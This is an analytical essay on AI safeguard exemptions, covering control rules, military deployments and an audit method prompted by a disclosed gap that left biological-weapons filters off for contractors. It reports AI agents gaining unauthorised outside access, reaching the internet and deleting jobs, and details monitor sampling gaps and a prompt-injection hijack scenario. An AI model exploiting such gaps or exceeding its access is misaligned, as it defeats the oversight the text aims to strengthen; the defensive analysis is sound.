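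Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic met its own standard. In the public version of its 2025 safeguards report, the entry for trusted users refers to a short passage on access controls, which says that the company vets exempt users manually. The report mentions monitoring and security requirements elsewhere but doesn't compare the protection before and after an exemption. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, so such a comparison may exist internally.

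The main body of the July 2026 policy doesn't repeat the equivalence clause. Anthropic still plans to keep access controls for trusted users who are exempt from its classifiers. It also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products. This standard covers exempt users too, but it is less useful for judging a single exemption, because a small tier could be far riskier than ordinary access and still add little to the total risk.

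Public guidance doesn't settle the question either. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists access for vetted users as a possible safety measure but doesn't limit how many safeguards may be removed for them. SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines compensating controls as replacements that give equivalent or comparable protection. This definition is close to Anthropic's 2025 wording and has the same measurement problem.

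### Keeping either blocking or monitoring

A simpler alternative is never to remove both blocking and monitoring for the same customer, so the provider keeps some way to stop or notice misuse.

A dishonest customer can try more than once, and monitoring can end the whole series of attempts. The hypothetical figures seem to conflict with this rule because they cover only a single attempt, which succeeds 20% of the time without classifiers and monitoring, a combination the rule forbids, and 30% of the time without refusals and classifiers, which it allows.

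Suppose a customer makes up to five attempts, and the provider closes the account as soon as monitoring detects one. If only monitoring remains, it misses each attempt 30% of the time, so the expected number of successes is

0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.43.

If only refusal training remains, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and nothing closes the account, so the expected number of successes in five attempts is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The two combinations are almost equal after two attempts, and the one without monitoring is worse from the third onwards. Monitoring is therefore more useful than its miss rate for a single attempt suggests, because it can also reveal that the provider approved the wrong customer.

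The advantage disappears if a single answer can cause serious harm, or if the attacker's method evades the monitoring every time. The provider should keep the classifiers for those threats. The rule also needs to define monitoring. Software that alerts only the customer shouldn't count if the customer might be dishonest.

### A risk limit for each tier

A provider could instead decide how much risk it will accept from each access tier. Let n be the number of people in the tier, a the average number of harmful attempts each person makes in a year, and e the chance that an attempt succeeds. The tier stays within a limit L if

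n × a × e ≤ L.

Suppose the limit L is 0.01 successful attempts a year, and 100 people in the tier each make an average of 0.001 harmful attempts a year. If the provider removes only the classifiers, the tier produces 100 × 0.001 × 0.06 = 0.006 successes a year, which is within the limit. If the provider also removes monitoring, the figure rises to 0.02, twice the limit.

Unlike the other rules, a risk limit accounts for growth. If the tier without classifiers grows from 100 people to 1,000, it produces 0.06 successes a year, six times the limit, even though nobody has lost another layer.

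The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the true value of a. If it is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the original tier is already at six times the limit. A provider under commercial pressure could approve almost any tier by assuming a lower value. The limit also has to depend on the harm, since a successful attempt to write malware usually matters much less than a successful attempt to make a biological weapon.

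### How other fields suspend protections

Companies use separation of duties to prevent fraud, so the employee who enters a payment can't also approve it. NIST recommends the same principle for access to computer systems. The principle supports using different reviewers for different exemptions. But a second employee checks each payment, whereas a reviewer checks an AI customer once, before what may be thousands of requests. A closer equivalent would be to have a second person at the customer's organization approve each session with reduced safeguards.

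Process plants sometimes have to bypass a safety system for repairs. Under the international standard IEC 61511, a plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. This resembles Anthropic's 2025 clause, but plant engineers can often estimate failure rates from equipment records. Turning off an alarm also doesn't make a valve more likely to leak, whereas attackers look for exempt accounts.

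The US trusted-traveller programme TSA PreCheck seems to break the one-layer rule. After one background check, members can usually leave laptops and liquids in their bags and keep their belts on, though they still go through screening and officers can select any member for a fuller check. AI providers could copy the random checks by having staff review a sample of exempt sessions. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because a scanner can detect a gun whatever the passenger's reason for travelling, but attack code can look the same whether a tester or a criminal requests it. An airport also checks that the traveller is the person who was vetted, while an API key works for anyone who has it.

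### Choosing between the rules

The one-layer rule is probably the best default, because staff can apply it quickly and an auditor can check it. But when one task needs both fewer refusals and fewer classifier blocks on the same topic, a single status should be able to remove both layers, provided that monitoring continues and a reviewer outside the sales team approves the compensating controls.

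No status should remove both blocking and monitoring, because the provider would then rely on refusals that many jailbreaks can defeat and would have little chance of discovering a mistake. Risk limits are too uncertain to use for approving individual customers, but they could help a provider decide how large a tier may become before it needs another review.

Three hard cases show where the rules disagree:

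| Customer | One-layer rule | Equal compensating controls | Never remove both blocking and monitoring | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence laboratory that wants no biology classifiers and no retention | No single approval for both | Possible with strong vetting and customer-held logs | Only with monitoring that works without ordinary retention | Depends on the limit for biology |
| Outside safety tester who needs a model without refusals or classifiers | Forbidden | Probably possible for a short, isolated test | Allowed if monitoring continues | Probably allowed |
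| Government customer on a network the provider can't observe | Forbidden if blocking is also off | Very hard to demonstrate | Allowed only if classifiers stay on or independent staff monitor use | Provider can't estimate it |

### A biodefence laboratory

Suppose a laboratory with 20 scientists develops treatments for dangerous pathogens. Biology classifiers block much of its work, and its contracts prevent it from leaving research data with an outside company.

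The provider should first try to separate the two needs. The scientists might ask general questions about pathogens on a project with ordinary retention, and analyse confidential results on another project with the classifiers on. This fails if the confidential results are about the features that make a pathogen dangerous, which seems quite likely in biodefence.

In that case, customer-held logs are the best option. Suppose monitoring with those logs misses 60% of harmful attempts, twice as many as the provider's usual system. Without classifiers, an attempt would succeed 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. For equivalent protection, vetting would have to make the laboratory's accounts 40 times less likely than ordinary ones to carry a harmful attempt. That is demanding, but less so than the factor of 67 needed without any monitoring.

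Whether a risk limit allows one status to remove more than one layer depends almost entirely on where the provider sets the limit. If each scientist makes an average of 0.001 harmful attempts a year, the laboratory produces 20 × 0.001 × 0.12 = 0.0024 successes a year, well within the earlier limit of 0.01. But a provider might reasonably choose a limit of 0.001 for biological weapons, and then even ordinary monitoring without classifiers, at 0.0012 successes a year, would slightly exceed it.

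The provider could grant the exemption to named scientists for the pathogens they study, with alerts going to both the provider and a biosecurity officer who doesn't work on the project. If the laboratory's contracts forbid anyone, even the laboratory itself, from storing a copy, the provider should keep the biology classifiers on.

### An outside safety tester

Anthropic required its own 2025 tests of dangerous abilities to use models without refusal training or similar protections. It also required at least some further training to reduce refusals, since a determined attacker might train a model the same way. An outside tester may therefore need a model without refusals or classifiers, plus fine-tuning access, for a single experiment.

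The one-layer rule would make that experiment impossible under one approval, and splitting the work wouldn't help. The rule would also conflict with the EU code, which calls for developers to give independent evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

Compensating controls are easier to arrange here than for most customers. The provider can limit access to a few named people for a few weeks, supply the model in an isolated environment, and delete the fine-tuned version afterwards. Isolation is also necessary because the model may take harmful actions during a test, as Anthropic learned when its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

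Ten testers working for four weeks, with monitoring as the only remaining layer, would produce about 0.0002 successes at the hypothetical rate of 0.001 attempts per person per year. This figure is low in large part because the testers work for only four weeks.

Monitoring may be harder to agree on. Testers sometimes want to keep their questions from the developer, which could otherwise train a model to do well on them. This is a legitimate concern, but it doesn't require deleting the logs. An independent organisation could hold them and open them only if there were signs of misuse.

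### A classified government network

Military customers present the hardest case because the provider may be unable to see the traffic once it delivers the model. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies had agreed to put AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use".

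The companies differ in how much control they keep:

| | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms | Anthropic's account of its deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of safety settings | OpenAI | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Anthropic can't change the model after deployment |
| Provider's view of use | Cleared staff are involved; extent unclear | Unknown | None |
| Provider's power to stop use | It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms | Reportedly no veto | No technical means |

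OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the most protective arrangement. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, including classifiers it can run and update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved. The company says it isn't supplying models without guardrails or safety training.

If this description is accurate, OpenAI keeps its blocking and perhaps some monitoring. It claims it can independently verify that the department doesn't use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Its cleared staff would need to see enough of the traffic to do that, and OpenAI doesn't say how much they see.

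It is less certain whether the exemption also covers the model's refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final contract doesn't contain this phrase. A government lawyer first told The Intercept the document was the signed version, then withdrew that statement. The government redacted the matching section of the later contract for classified networks.

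Even if OpenAI had accepted the clause, it would not necessarily have removed every safeguard, because the wording concerns refusals and OpenAI could still run its classifiers separately. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, read the phrase more broadly and told The Intercept that it probably meant little or no safeguards. An auditor should mark refusal training as "unknown" and ask about each layer.

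Google's reported terms give the government more control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the company has no veto over how the government uses its models. Both outlets draw on reporting by The Information, and the full terms are secret. If Google also can't monitor the traffic, one government contract could remove both blocking and monitoring.

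Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not see its models and had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In a parallel case, the government did not dispute that Anthropic couldn't alter the model after deployment, according to S&P Global. Refusal training would remain because it is part of the model, but Anthropic couldn't suspend a user or fix a new weakness on its own. Its 2025 policy required it to document how models in a partner's environment would meet its safeguard standard, which it did internally but kept the details confidential.

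The remote control that lets a provider safeguard its model also poses a danger to the military. The government's lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with operations. A commander can't rely on a system that a company might switch off during a battle, and an enemy who broke into the company could misuse the same control. The provider therefore can't simply demand the controls it would have over a commercial customer.

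A developer may also lose the contract if it insists on restrictions. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Defense Department demanded access for "all lawful purposes". By September 2026, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge overturned the designation in August, but a second case, under a different law, was still pending in another court in September.

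Contract limits can't replace the missing safeguards, because they don't block or reveal a request. Lawfare argues that OpenAI's restrictions mostly refer to outside laws and policies, which leaves much of their interpretation to the Pentagon. OpenAI says the contract applies those laws and policies as they stood when the company signed. But OpenAI would have to find out about a violation before it could end the contract.

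The danger of letting one status remove several safeguards depends on the threat. An outside thief would have trouble reaching a classified network. The government could probably catch a rogue employee by monitoring its own systems. Neither protection helps if senior officials order the misuse, since the people who receive the monitoring alerts may work for those officials.

A provider could reduce this risk without holding a remote switch. It could build classifiers into the delivered system and relax them only for the unit's mission, so that a logistics office can't get detailed help with pathogens. The logs could stay on the classified network, with alerts going to cleared inspectors outside the unit's chain of command. If the government refuses both fixed classifiers and independent monitoring, the provider shouldn't supply a model with reduced refusals, because it would have no reason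 to trust any remaining layer.

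## Checking which exemptions are actually in force

A provider can follow every rule for granting exemptions and still leave people unprotected if its software removes safeguards without anyone's approval. This happened on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where a flag meant for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Eleven months without the filters

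Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to The Next Web, the gap affected about 50,000 contractors, who produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same figures.

The contractors weren't customers, and nobody had approved an exemption for them. The same flag also stopped the logging of flagged traffic, so the records that might have revealed the problem were never created.

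The vendors' loose vetting did little to make up for this. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers, and nothing prompted anyone to read the raw transcripts. The models' refusal training may still have applied, though neither account mentions it. An auditor shouldn't assume it did, because feedback platforms often serve models that are still in training.

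Neither account explains how Anthropic found the gap. The company had planned checks that might have caught it early. In its safeguards report of May 2025, the month the gap opened, Anthropic said it would list its deployed models in each place people can use them and confirm that it could still provide classifiers and monitoring there. It also promised to test whether safeguards worked consistently across its "product surfaces". These checks missed the feedback platform, possibly because it isn't a product.

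Anthropic later scanned the transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the remaining 62. They also read 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts. Among all the transcripts they read, they identified a few conversations that could have had both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

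The short conversations are only moderately reassuring, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and one person could have spread a long project over many conversations, as the group in Yemen did. The Next Web doesn't report whether Anthropic compared each contractor's conversations with one another. Anthropic could also have used the safety-testing transcripts to check the scan, since it knew that people had been trying to get harmful answers in them. The share of those transcripts that the scan flagged would give some idea of how much it missed elsewhere.

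Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed. It had already missed other controls that weren't working. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored ran agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company noticed only when one of the agents deleted many jobs. In another, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data failed for several generations of models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that such mistakes often last a long time, and that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them without a jailbreak.

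Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable, but that isn't evidence that their settings have fewer gaps.

### Finding every source of traffic

An auditor should start with the servers that run the models, because they process every request, while a list of customers or products may leave out contractors and internal tools. The auditor can add up the output for each known source of requests, such as the public API, cloud resellers, employees, contractors and outside testers, and compare the total with everything the servers produced. If the servers produced 500 billion words in a month and the known sources account for 492 billion, the auditor needs an explanation for the other eight billion.

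Anthropic knew that its feedback platforms existed, so this count alone wouldn't have revealed the gap. Each source also needs a row in the table of safeguards, with every cell marked "unknown" until someone tests it.

For monitoring, the auditor should record the share of traffic covered as well as entering "kept" in the cell, because monitoring can be kept but cover very little. Anthropic's monitors of its own staff's AI use read 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other API traffic in which a model used tools. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, all the security incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating happened in the part sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor has a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten harmful requests, and the chance reaches 50% only after about 350 requests.

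### Comparing live settings with approvals

The auditor next needs two lists, one of the exemptions that staff approved and one of the settings now in force for each account, project and key. Differences between them call for different responses:

| Live setting | Approval on record | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard off | None | Restore it and search any stored traffic for misuse |
| Safeguard off for the whole account | One project only | Restore it everywhere else |
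| Safeguard off | Expired | Restore it unless the customer renews |
| Safeguard on | Still valid | Ask whether the customer still needs the approval |

An unused approval, as in the last row, lets a thief switch on the exemption without having to persuade anyone. It is easy to ignore because the customer is still protected.

Customer settings might not include a flag like the one on the contractors' traffic, so engineers should search the code for every condition that can turn off a safeguard and record everything else that each condition changes. A language model could do much of this search. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to its codebase, internal documents and staff messages so that it could check a draft section of the August report for omissions, and the check took 24 minutes. An engineer would still have to test the search results, since the code in the repository may differ from the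 code on the servers.

Outside auditors need similar access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They reviewed the models' own behaviour, but the same limitation would apply to an audit of exemptions. Readers of Anthropic's risk report in February 2026 could not have learned from it that the feedback platforms had no filters, because Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms.

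### Sending harmless test requests

Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file that their scanners deliberately treat as a virus, so that anyone can check whether a scanner is running. An AI provider can do the same with its classifiers by choosing a meaningless phrase for each topic and setting the classifiers to block it. The auditor then sends the phrases through every configuration, meaning every combination of model, safeguards and retention terms in use:

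| Configuration | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No exemptions | The provider blocks every phrase, and its monitoring team gets an alert |
| Reduced filtering for security work | The security phrase gets through, but the biology phrase doesn't |
| Reduced filtering with stored traffic | The security phrase gets through and appears in the monitoring records |
| No retention | The provider blocks every phrase and keeps no copy beyond what its terms allow |

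The auditor should send these requests from a real contractor's screen or from the type of account a customer uses. An engineer's test account may have different flags, so it could pass every test while the contractors remain unprotected.

A blocked phrase shows that the classifier is connected, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises real misuse or test the model's refusals. To test refusals, the auditor can ask each exempt configuration harmless questions that the standard model reliably declines, and compare the answers.

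These tests take so little effort that they can be run every day and after every software update. If Anthropic had sent a test phrase from a contractor's account each day, it would probably have found the gap on the first day. It has since built a similar check for another kind of misconfiguration, after models in its security tests reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. A classifier now detects unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

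The auditor should also find out what happens when a classifier stops working. Ideally the user gets an error message. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers failed and the model answered harmful requests anyway, it would consider this somewhat worse than a period when universal jailbreaks were available. An engineer can switch off the classifier in a test environment and see whether the next request returns an error or an answer.

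### Expired grants and slow revocations

A search for expired approvals will miss those that never had an end date. For these, the auditor can check when someone last used the exemption, whether the named users still work for the customer, and whether the original project is still running.

To time a revocation, the auditor sends a test phrase every few seconds from an exempt account and asks the staff on duty to withdraw the exemption. The auditor then measures the time from that request until every server blocks the phrase. Sessions that were already open and cloud platforms that resell the model need separate tests, because either might keep using the old settings. Repeating the exercise at a weekend is worthwhile.

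The time that detection takes also needs to be measured. When contractors obtained an API key from Anthropic, the key gave access to Mythos Preview for two weeks. The company took only 90 minutes of that time to contain the incident, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. A faster response could make a large difference against an automated attack. The intruder who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes could have sent about nine million in 90 minutes at the same rate.

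### Counting joint exemptions

Once the auditor knows which exemptions are really in force, measuring their correlation takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 200 have reduced filtering and 300 have no-retention terms. If the exemptions were unrelated, the expected number of accounts with both would be

10,000 × (200/10,000) × (300/10,000) = 6.

If the auditor finds 120 accounts with both exemptions, that is 20 times the number expected by chance. In that case, 60% of the accounts with reduced filtering also have no-retention terms, compared with 1.8% of all other accounts.

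Small differences may be due to chance. Eight or nine joint holders would be unremarkable, but 12 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so 12 is worth checking, and 120 couldn't plausibly be due to chance.

The next question is why so many accounts hold both exemptions. If only 500 enterprise accounts can apply for either one, the number expected to hold both by chance is 200 × 300 / 500 = 120, so shared eligibility explains the whole excess. If 1,000 accounts were eligible, the expected number would be only 60. The other 60 might come from a single approval that grants both exemptions, from reviewers who rely on each other's decisions, or from customers who need both.

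The auditor should repeat the count for projects and API keys. If 90 of the 120 customers keep the two exemptions on separate projects, as the hypothetical bank did, only 30 have a project with both safeguards removed. If there is a third exemption, such as fine-tuning access, the auditor also needs to count the customers who hold all three, because the counts for each pair don't determine that number.

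The 120 joint holders are only 1.2% of accounts, but they can produce a large share of the harm. At the success rates in the earlier hypothetical example, they would produce about 40% of the successful harmful attempts, assuming that reduced filtering means no classifiers at all and that every account is equally likely to carry a harmful attempt. If there were only six joint holders and the total for each exemption stayed the same, they would produce about 3%.

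Even six joint holders could be too many if attackers look for them. If each is ten times as likely as any other account to be used for a harmful attempt, about 22% of successful attempts would come from those six. One of them might belong to a company with thousands of users. An auditor should therefore report the number of joint holders, and the number of people who can use their accounts, alongside the ratio. A provider with two joint holders where 0.1 would be expected by chance has the same ratio of 20, but it can examine both accounts by hand.

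### A separate safety case for each configuration

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report works much like one. Its evidence includes a test in which the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts. Anthropic made these prompts by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. The test is useful evidence only about accounts with the classifiers on.

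Anthropic made a separate argument for customers whom it had exempted from the classifiers, based on vetting, monitoring and the security of their keys. Neither argument worked for the contractors, who had no classifiers and whom Anthropic hadn't vetted itself. A safety case should therefore list every configuration in use and state a claim for each:

| Configuration | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
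| Default service | Refusals and classifiers stop most misuse, and monitoring finds much of the rest | Attacks on the system that customers actually use |
| Reduced filtering, stored traffic | Vetting keeps harmful attempts rare, and monitoring catches them in time | Vetting records and simulated misuse |
| Reduced filtering, no retention | The remaining controls are enough without stored traffic | Tests of any replacement monitoring and of the people who answer its alerts |
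| Fine-tuned model | This version still refuses harmful requests | Tests of this version |
| Contractor platform | The filters are on, and the vendors' checks are adequate | Test phrases sent from contractors' screens and a review of the vendors |

In simulated misuse, staff carry out a harmless imitation of a harmful project to test whether monitoring detects it. In 2025, Anthropic said it would do something close to this by running its monitoring classifiers on the systems its paid testers were attacking and measuring how often the classifiers caught someone getting past the defences.

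Every claim should name the model version, the permitted topics, the number of users and the date of the evidence. Four exemptions that can each be on or off give 16 possible configurations, and most providers probably need only a few. The software can reject any configuration without an approved safety case. An engineer who adds a flag would then have to explain which safeguards it removes before it could apply to any traffic.

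The case for an exempt configuration also has to cover attackers who have no account. An agent with a classifier exemption might read a web page containing hidden instructions and start working for whoever wrote them. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way, partly because criminals would already profit from hijacking agents for free computing, yet it knows of no large operation that has succeeded. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against an attack on one laboratory's agent, which could be worth much more effort to the attacker than a little free computing.

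One missing configuration can change the conclusion for the whole service. In February 2026, Anthropic rated as very low the risk that its models would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It corrected the rating to low after it found the contractor gap.

### When to reopen an approval

In 2025 Anthropic listed changes that would make it reassess its safeguards, including new threats, leaked credentials from exempt organisations and inconsistencies between products. If a change could seriously weaken its argument for those safeguards, a senior official would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Thirty days is reasonable for a gradual change in the threat but far too slow for a leaked key. The extortionists who used a stolen key for roughly three weeks would have finished before the deadline.

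For an individual exemption, a provider should restore the safeguard first and investigate afterwards if:

- someone finds the customer's key or login details outside its control;
- requests move outside the approved topics or start coming from unfamiliar networks;
- the logs or alerts that justified the exemption stop arriving;
- a test phrase gets through somewhere the approval doesn't cover.

Other changes call for a new review, but the exemption can usually stay on in the meantime. The customer might have a new owner, different staff, a new purpose, a second exemption or a more capable model, or it might want to build a public product on the exempt account. The provider may also have changed its defaults, which can leave an exempt customer with fewer safeguards than the original reviewer expected.

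An absence of alerts should also prompt a check. The classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues described flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the contractors' 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags, and even a hundredth of that rate would have produced several hundred. Contractors' traffic differs from customers', so the exact number was unpredictable, but a monitoring team that saw no flags from 50,000 people had good reason to send a test request.
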